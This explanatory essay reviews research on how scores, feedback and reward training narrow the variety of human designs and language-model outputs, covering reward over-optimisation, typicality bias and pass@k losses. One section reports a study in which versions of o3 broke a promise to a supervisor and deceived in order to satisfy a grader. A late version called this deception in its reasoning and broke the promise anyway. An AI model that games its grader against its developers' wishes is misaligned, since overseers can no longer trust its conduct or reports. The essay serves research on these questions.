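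A rough calculation suggests that the goal-agnostic group may have lost at least as much as the goal-aligned group. If the average fall in the goal-aligned group was close to its median of 0.048, the average in the other group must have been about 0.066 to give 0.057 overall. This is only a guess, because a few people with very large losses could have pulled the goal-aligned group's average well above its median. Still, the published results don't show that a score narrows people's designs more when it is aligned with the goal.

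If the score did contribute to the loss, the way people worked may explain why. Someone with a chair that scores 75 can raise the score by adjusting one slider, save the result, then adjust another. Going back to the plain grey chair would probably lower the score. A person who wanted to avoid that would save several versions of the same chair, much as logo designers stayed close to a highly rated entry. The researchers found that people worked longer on single settings, which fits this explanation, but they did not test whether the people who did so most also lost the most variety.

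The experiment shows that people can watch a score after every adjustment, raise it when that is useful and still produce clearly different chairs. This is evidence against the strong claim that any visible score quickly leads people to a single solution. But participants were under little pressure to raise the score, since they didn't have to follow it and their hourly pay gave them no financial reason to. Reward training puts much more pressure on a model, because every update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

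### When the goal was to be unique

The goal-aligned score rewarded resemblance to other people's chairs, which is a sensible way to measure dependability but an odd way to measure uniqueness. In this respect it resembled a judge with a typicality bias. Someone who invented a completely new kind of chair would lose points for every setting that differed from the pilot chairs.

Nath and colleagues found that the unique pilot chairs had less in common with one another than the cheerful or dependable ones did, probably because a chair can be unusual in many ways. As a result, the score for the unique goal changed less sharply from one design to another. People with the cheerful or dependable goal rated the goal-aligned score as more useful than the goal-agnostic one. People with the unique goal rated the two scores about equally on usefulness and on how well they matched expectations.

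Yet people designing unique chairs said they referred to the score about as much as everyone else. Their final scores did not differ significantly from those for cheerful chairs, and neither did the advantage of the goal-aligned score over the goal-agnostic one. With at most 60 people for each combination of goal and score, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is uncertain whether people who doubted the score followed it anyway. Nath and colleagues suggest that a goal like uniqueness may need a score that rewards good designs from across the range of possible chairs.

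### Variety between people

All these measurements compare chairs designed by the same person. But for everyone who had the same goal and saw the goal-aligned score, the formula was the same, and so was the highest-scoring chair. If they followed the score, different people's chairs should have become more alike, and these measurements could miss that completely.

Suppose one designer saves chairs with seat heights of 0.1 and 0.3, and another saves chairs with heights of 0.7 and 0.9. Both then follow the same score and save chairs with heights of 0.4 and 0.6. Each designer's own chairs are 0.2 apart both before and after, so neither has lost any variety. But the average distance between one designer's chairs and the other's has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

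An experiment on writing shows why the two measures should be kept separate. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI refining their own ideas. The AI's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings but made the whole pool of metaphors less varied, which the individual ratings alone would not have revealed. When the AI only refined people's own ideas, the pool kept its variety.

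Nath and colleagues report that participants' chairs were closer to the score's best chair when the score was goal-aligned than when it was goal-agnostic. This doesn't necessarily show that people were converging, because the goal-aligned best chair is an average of earlier participants' designs, while each goal-agnostic one is random. People's chairs would probably be closer to the average one even if they never looked at the score.

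Measuring the distance between different people's chairs would be a better test. The 59 people who designed cheerful chairs with the goal-aligned score were all scored by the same formula, while each of the 57 with a goal-agnostic score had a different formula. Both groups had the same goal and the same amount of practice. If different people's chairs became more alike in the first group than in the second, the shared, goal-aligned score would be the most likely cause.

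## When the score is a poor stand-in for the goal

A person who maximised the chair score would produce the average of earlier participants' chairs, which might not be very cheerful. Any reward that only stands in for a goal can be over-optimised in this way.

### The score rises and the results fall

To observe this over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, but human judgments are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

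They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Under both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the researchers pushed the proxy's score higher. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

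reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constant a reflects the early improvement and b the later damage. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero when d reaches 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

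Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose half the variation in the proxy's scores comes from true quality and half from noise. Answers that score two points above the mean will then average only one point above it in true quality, but higher-scoring answers will still tend to be better. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

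In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much more feedback helps

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that

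gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further from the original doesn't raise the ceiling. Adding comparisons still raises it, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by about 40%.

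Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, rather than training a model by reinforcement learning, and no people judged the answers. Their proof gives an upper limit on the gain, but this limit does not explain why quality falls after the peak.

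More comparisons bring a proxy closer to its judge, but the judge's preferences may also differ from the goal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap but leave it out of their experiment, which treats the gold model as correct by definition. A judge's typicality bias is one example of this gap. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward that predicts people's preferences perfectly can still favour conventional answers. Over-optimising such a reward can narrow a model's output by moving it towards answers that were already common.

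### A judge who prefers the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe such a judge with a simple formula. The reward for answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The reference model's probability for an answer serves as the measure of typicality, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives familiar text a high probability. The weight α is the strength of the bias. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β). The bonus contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

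π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

Suppose three answers are equally good and the reference model gives them in the ratio 4:2:1. With an unbiased judge, the ratio stays the same. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the ratio becomes 16:4:1. The most common answer's share rises from 57% to 76%, and the rarest answer's share falls from 14% to 5%. The effective number of answers drops from 2.6 to just under 2.

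The average reward has gone up, but no answer is better or worse than before, so someone who reads one answer at a time would notice no decline. The model has over-optimised its reward only if variety was part of the goal, as it would be for a person who asks for ten ideas.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to have the higher helpfulness rating than one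 that was less typical by the same amount.

These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for the best policy, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average amounts to about 0.003 on the total. If the reward is on the same scale as in the estimate, the power is only about 1.03 when β is 0.1, reaches 2 when β is about 0.003, and is nearly 4 when β is 0.001. Even a power of 1.03 has some effect, because whole answers can differ enormously in probability, but the bias greatly sharpens a model's output only when the KL penalty is weak.

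Some of what looks like bias may also be good judgment. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer or better organised one may also be more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, encountered this problem when they tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good. Raising the randomness of a model's word choices made its stories less predictable, but one of the four they read contradicted itself about whether a river still existed. In a blind comparison of eight pairs of stories, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six. This is a tiny sample with only two readers, but it suggests that α reflects a preference for coherent stories as well as familiar ones.

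### Asking for several answers at once

If typicality bias narrows the range of answers to a request for one joke, a different request might avoid the problem. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes.

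The table compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first score is the mean distance in meaning between answers, expressed as a percentage and averaged over several models. The second is people's rating, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
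| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling raised the distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of asking for one answer at a time. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, already achieved 59% to 89% of the gain in distance. The probabilities made more difference in the human ratings, mainly for stories. For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all the improvement people saw, but for stories they saw almost no improvement until the model also had to state probabilities.

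*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking a model to state probabilities with its answers has no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with an ordinary request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with an ordinary request and 93.8% with probabilities. The benefit of stating probabilities may therefore be limited to open-ended writing.

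Zhang and colleagues increased variety further by asking for five answers, each with a probability below some threshold. This doesn't seem to work for a single story from a small model. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, for a story that it would give a probability of under 10%, its stories were no less predictable than usual. The researchers suspect that it turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which is predictable for a model asked to be surprising.

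### Whether training changes a model's taste

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, so a bias acquired in training could feed into the next round. Suppose the first round squares the original probabilities, turning a ratio of 4:2:1 into 16:4:1. A second round with the same judge multiplies the result by the original probabilities again, giving 64:8:1. If the judge's bias had doubled between rounds, the second round would give 256:16:1.

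Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the bias grows, using two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Every version wrote stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers measured each story's predictability by its average surprise per token, where a token's surprise is the negative log of the probability a base model assigned to it.

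After training, the models wrote more predictable stories. As measured by a base model from the other family, stories from OLMo-2's trained versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those from its untrained version, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. But the models' preferences hardly changed when they judged which story was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

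The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a small change. The researchers calculate that the preference might have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair. OLMo-2's base version already had a preference of about 2.6 points, so it could have roughly doubled. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, which makes a preference for predictable writing hard to separate from a preference for the work of more fully trained models. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model's preferences narrow as fast as its writing.

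When asked which story was more creative, both base models nearly always preferred a story to the same words in random order. None of the trained versions did so reliably, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this version responded to "creative" as if it meant "unusual". A developer who tried to counter typicality bias by using such a model to judge creativity could end up rewarding nonsense.

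### Why the chair score failed for "unique"

The chair score has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' typicality bonus. It uses the pilot chairs as the reference distribution and has no separate term for true quality, so it works only to the extent that being typical of the pilot chairs means meeting the goal.

For a dependable chair, a score based on consensus may be close enough to the goal. If most people give dependable chairs thick legs, thick legs probably do make a chair look dependable. This reasoning fails for a unique chair, and Nath and colleagues themselves note that such a score undervalues real uniqueness. Collecting more pilot chairs would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

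A single slider shows how such a score narrows designs. Suppose seat heights in the pilot chairs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that the density at height x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). If new designers start with the same spread of choices and then favour each height in proportion to that density, the two factors multiply:

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) = exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²)

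This is a bell curve with variance σ²/2, half the original, so a standard deviation of 0.20 would fall to about 0.14. The same squaring turned 4:2:1 into 16:4:1, which is exactly the result it would give for the menus. The experiment doesn't show that people weighted their choices this way. The calculation only shows how the score would affect designers who followed it with that much pressure.

### When the score and the goal conflict

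The chair designers who saw a random score mostly kept working towards the stated goal. They tended to earn slightly more points when their random score happened to favour chairs close to the goal-aligned optimum. The correlation was weak (magnitude 0.14, p = 0.07), but we would expect it if people followed the score more readily when it agreed with the goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. What developers want and what the grader rewards usually coincide, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to see which one it followed.

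They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

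| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise less often than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far more often when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the models had an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

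Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts over harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so getting better at absorbing documents does not fully explain the trend. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

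These results are not enough to conclude that people resist bad scores and models do not. People could ignore a random score without losing anything, whereas in the o3 experiment the grader's score conflicted directly with what the developers wanted. A closer match would be to instruct people to design cheerful chairs but score them higher for gloomy ones.

The chair designers also had no financial reason to raise their score, and they saw it for only five minutes. The o3 versions received no reward during the test either, but their long training beforehand had reinforced whatever the grader scored highly.

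### When pay depends on the measure

People game measures when their income or position depends on them. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its branch staff demanding sales targets and paid bonuses for meeting them. Employees opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, and US regulators fined the bank in 2016. The number of accounts was meant to show how well the staff were serving customers, but the staff raised it without serving them better.

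*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for sudden jumps in test scores and suspicious strings of identical answers in Chicago's elementary schools. It estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The method catches only crude cheating, such as altering answer sheets. It misses drilling a class on likely questions, which also raises scores more than it improves learning.

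These cases weaken the contrast between the chair designers and o3. They also show that gaming a score doesn't require confusion about the goal. The bank's staff knew what a real customer was. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late version of o3 wrote in its reasoning that breaking its promise would be deception, and then broke it.

Neither case shows whether gaming the score makes designs more alike. Researchers could test this with the chair task by taking the people told to design unique chairs and paying some of them per point and the rest a flat wage. If those paid per point followed the score, they should save more ordinary chairs than the rest, despite having the same instruction.

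## Whether narrowing removes bad ideas or good ones

A client who needs one good logo loses nothing if narrowing removes only logos she would have rejected. If it also removes some of the best ones, how much she loses depends on how many ideas she can collect and how well she can choose among them.

### The average idea and the best idea

If ideas are independent and their quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

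mean + spread × m(n)

where the spread is the standard deviation and m(n) is a factor that grows with n, but more and more slowly. It is 0 for one idea, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table compares a designer whose ideas vary widely in quality with one whose ideas are better on average but closer together.

| Number of ideas | Mean 50, spread 15 | Mean 55, spread 10 |
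|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 58 | 61 |
| 4 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 | 73 | 70 |
| 100 | 88 | 80 |

The more consistent designer does better with up to three ideas, but the less consistent one does better with four or more, which is why the riskiness of original logos can be an advantage.

These figures assume that the client always recognises the best idea. If her judgment correlates with true quality at only 0.5, choosing among the ideas brings only half the gain, and the less consistent designer needs nearly 30 ideas to do better than the more consistent one.

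Spread in quality is also different from output diversity, since ten logos can look nothing alike and be equally good. But similarity still affects how good the best idea is likely to be, because near-copies tend to succeed or fail together. If the quality scores of any two of the first designer's ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of ten falls from 73 to 66, even though each idea is as likely to be excellent as before.

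### Feedback in logo contests

Wooten and Ulrich (2017), in *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, compared the average and best entries in six logo contests for consumer products, each lasting a week. Each day, they gave the designers no feedback, random feedback or directed feedback. Directed feedback closely tracked the quality of the entries. A panel of target consumers then rated every logo. Directed feedback was associated with higher average quality but not with better top entries. The top entries may even have been better with random feedback or none. Under directed feedback, the variance in quality fell as the contest went on.

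There were six contests for three kinds of feedback, an average of two each, so one or two unusually talented designers could explain the result about the best entries.

The pattern does not prove that good ideas disappeared either. If feedback had removed only the worst logos, the average would have risen, the variance would have fallen and the best entries would have stayed the same. However, directed feedback was also associated with more participation, and extra entries should have improved the best one by chance alone. The lack of any improvement weakly suggests that some good ideas were lost as well.

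A much larger study, *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017), is more favourable to feedback. It analysed 4,294 logo contests and found that ratings drove some designers away but helped those who stayed. A designer whose first entry earned one star had a 51% chance of doing better with her second if she had already seen the rating, and a 26% chance if she had not. For a first entry with four stars, the chances were 11% and 6%. In Gross's simulations, contests in which clients rated as many entries as they usually do produced 4.5 times as many top-rated designs as contests without ratings, and contests in which clients rated every entry produced 5.5 times as many.

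The two studies measure different things. A count of top-rated designs can rise because designers submit many variations of one successful logo, as designers who had received five stars tended to do. Five stars is also the highest rating, so we can't tell from the count whether the best design in a contest improved.

### Meetings about the goal

A product can become more valuable and less original at the same time. Ghosh and Wu (2020), in *Iterative Coordination and Innovation*, ran an experiment with Google at a one-day programming contest where 38 teams (112 people) wrote apps for social causes. A mentor visited each team every two hours. With randomly chosen teams, the mentor held a short meeting and asked what they had done, what they planned to do before the next visit and what their goals were for the end of the day. The mentor only greeted the other teams, for example by asking about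 lunch.

Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment rated the apps from 1 to 5. Teams that had the meetings scored 0.61 points higher on value, meaning how well the app served its intended users, and about half a point lower on novelty. The evidence for the drop in novelty is weaker (p < 0.10, or p < 0.05 after adjusting for the teams' experience and size). The teams with meetings also merged their code more often and made less use of advanced tools that took time to learn.

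In a follow-up, 210 people in 70 teams of three had an hour to design a product for a dorm room or apartment. After 20 minutes, a mentor met with every team and asked about its progress. Some teams also had to state their goals, and some of those had a second meeting after 40 minutes. The table shows the effect of each addition, with value and novelty in standard deviations.

| Addition | Value | Novelty | Sketches per team |
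|---|---|---|---|
| A question about goals | +0.79 | −0.49 | −1.1 |
| A second meeting | +0.49 | −0.57 | −1.2 |

The teams that discussed their goals more sketched fewer ideas but designed more valuable products, so sketching fewer ideas apparently did little harm to the products' value. The missing ideas would matter more to a company that wanted something new. Each team also submitted only one product, and a higher average helps most in that case. A company that could commission 38 apps and keep one would care about the best app, and the averages do not show which group produced it.

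Interruptions alone probably did not cause the loss of novelty, because the mentors interrupted both groups at the contest equally often. Returning to a task repeatedly can even broaden people's search. In *On Repeat*, Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026) had people build connected words from Scrabble letters, using only nouns on one board and only verbs on another. People who switched back and forth between the boards did 15 to 28 percentage points better than those who finished one before starting the other. In a second experiment, which supplied the words, people who switched were also more likely to clear a board and start again.

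### One attempt or many

Language models face the same trade-off on problems with a right answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, or pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. After reward training, it might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems.

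| Attempts (k) | Before training: 10% and 10% | After training: 90% and 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

A user should prefer the trained model when asking once, but the base model when they can ask 64 times and check every answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained on right-or-wrong rewards did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

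More randomness did not undo the loss. When the researchers raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its word choices were as unpredictable as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model. Adding a KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not help either. It left success on a single attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Luck could explain part of the base models' advantage. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries 23% of the time, and a model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to be lucky. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had answered correctly. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.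 They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

### Problems that drop out of reach

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO, because no attempt scores above the group's average. Training on other problems also changes the same weights, so the model can lose the rare solution before it is ever rewarded for it.

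Zhou's remedy is to try each problem eight times with the base model before training on it. If every attempt fails, training leaves out the reward for that problem and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's answers. On a set of olympiad-level problems, models trained this way did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO, both when allowed one attempt per problem and when allowed many.

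*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more uniform. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth round, average success on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% for a single attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% for 256 attempts.

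When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their method can learn from such problems because it gives wrong answers a negative reward, which makes the model less likely to repeat them. They then developed a version that weights each problem by how much further training on it is likely to raise pass@k. The table compares this version with GRPO on an easier and a harder test.

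| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted by expected gain | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted method is slightly less accurate on single attempts but avoids the loss at 256 attempts. Its ten-point gain over the base model on AIME amounts to only three problems, since the test has 30.

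Zhou's remedy shields the hardest problems from the reward, while Chen and colleagues' concentrates training on them. Both improve on GRPO when a model has many attempts, so it remains unclear which problems developers should train on.

### Whether reward training can add new abilities

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it starts solving new problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number that it had solved no longer were. But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If the model's true success rate on the problem is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

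In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reduced this uncertainty by allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. They examined ProRL, a small model that had received unusually long reward training designed to keep it exploring. Its second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight trained models they compared, though often slightly. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23, out of more than 2,900.

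The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

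Mazes provide a clearer case of a new ability. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a base model that works with images and text solved none of the longer mazes in as many as 512 attempts. After reward training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that would fit this result. A long problem requires many correct steps in a row, so small improvements at each step multiply. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises that chance to 90%, it succeeds about one time in three.

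Adding a few examples from a stronger model may extend a model's abilities further. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, continued with reward training, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models and three tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

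This result does not show what reward can do alone, because the teacher's solutions can contain methods the model would never have tried. Wu and colleagues compared imitation and reward using the same base model and problems. Imitation maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics tests, while reward training reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reward-trained model was ahead with one attempt (41% against 36%) but behind with 256 (55% against 67%). Imitation had made Olmo 3's answers much more alike, so a model's answers can probably become more uniform in meaning even as it learns to solve more problems.

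Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. At first, training reinforces successful choices that the model already makes often. Once these choices can hardly become more likely, a rare choice can start to catch up, but only if it earns more reward than the common ones.

This theory predicts early narrowing and later expansion, but Chen and colleagues saw most gains early and growing losses later. Wu and colleagues found that on two tests, a model solved more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end.

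*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. The evidence supports the conclusion that ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards usually leaves a model able to solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, but that changes to the training can reduce or reverse this loss. This is narrower than the conclusion Yue and colleagues drew, which was that the base model sets the limit. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had far fewer, so they do not establish a limit for larger models.

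### Counting only the good outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good. They therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", which does not count variety among bad outputs.

The researchers gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described some input and left the model to decide what to do with it. The models wrote 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. One version of the score is

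effective diversity = (number of different valid programs) / (number of programs written)

If a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32 and all 8 do different things, it scores 25%. If a preference-tuned model writes 30 valid programs out of 32 and they do 15 different things, it scores 47%, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning because they wrote many more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the supervised models did. The loss of variety among correct answers in Olmo 3 is therefore compatible with higher effective diversity.

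Some of the advantage comes from how the researchers combine quality and variety. For each pair of stories, they multiply the two quality scores together, then multiply the result by one minus the stories' similarity. If every quality score rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the product of the two scores would rise from 0.25 to 0.49, so the combined score would nearly double even if the stories were no more varied. For programs, they also use a score that compares outputs in pairs and counts a valid program and a broken one as completely different. A model that wrote sixteen copies of one valid program and sixteen broken ones would get 52% on that score.

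The ranking could also change with the number of attempts. In the example above, suppose the preference-tuned model can produce only those 15 programs, while the base model keeps producing new ones at the same rate. After 64 attempts, the base model would have 16 different valid programs and the tuned model would still have 15. The extra attempts are useful only if the broken programs are easy to discard. A computer can test programs by running them, but a person looking for a good story would have to read every attempt.

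## How far the narrowing spreads and how long it lasts

The harm from narrowing also depends on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. A designer who keeps drawing wheat can see the logos she has already made. Her fixation affects only one project and may be gone by next week, and her rivals are drawing other things. A language model differs from her in all four respects, although some of the differences are smaller than they first appear.

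### Remembering earlier ideas

A chatbot writing a lighthouse story has no record of the ones it wrote in other conversations, but its earlier answers in the same conversation are part of the text it is continuing.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared both situations with people. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one idea at a time, and asked GPT-4o for the same in 99 separate conversations. A language model then sorted each idea by fitness area, need met and product type, using 28 categories in all. A set of travel dumbbells, for example, falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

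The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten conversations with GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. Each idea fills three categories, so ten people who each asked GPT-5.6 Sol for one idea would have received nearly the same kind of product.

With each idea after the first, people and GPT-4o both added about 1.02 new categories out of a possible three. Choosing categories at random would add about 1.75. Deng and colleagues describe this as fixation in both, though some of the shortfall must come from the task, because categories such as furniture include few fitness products.

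These rates imply that ten ideas from one GPT-4o conversation covered about 12 categories, more than the first ideas from ten conversations did. One person's ten ideas also covered about 12 categories, but ten people's first ideas covered more, at 14.3. Continuing one conversation may therefore produce more varied ideas from GPT-4o than starting a new one for each idea, whereas with people it is better to ask more of them.

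Asking for a list of jokes or poems likewise produced more variety than asking for one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to a request for a single metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 132 contained several metaphors anyway. The models compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in those 132 answers.

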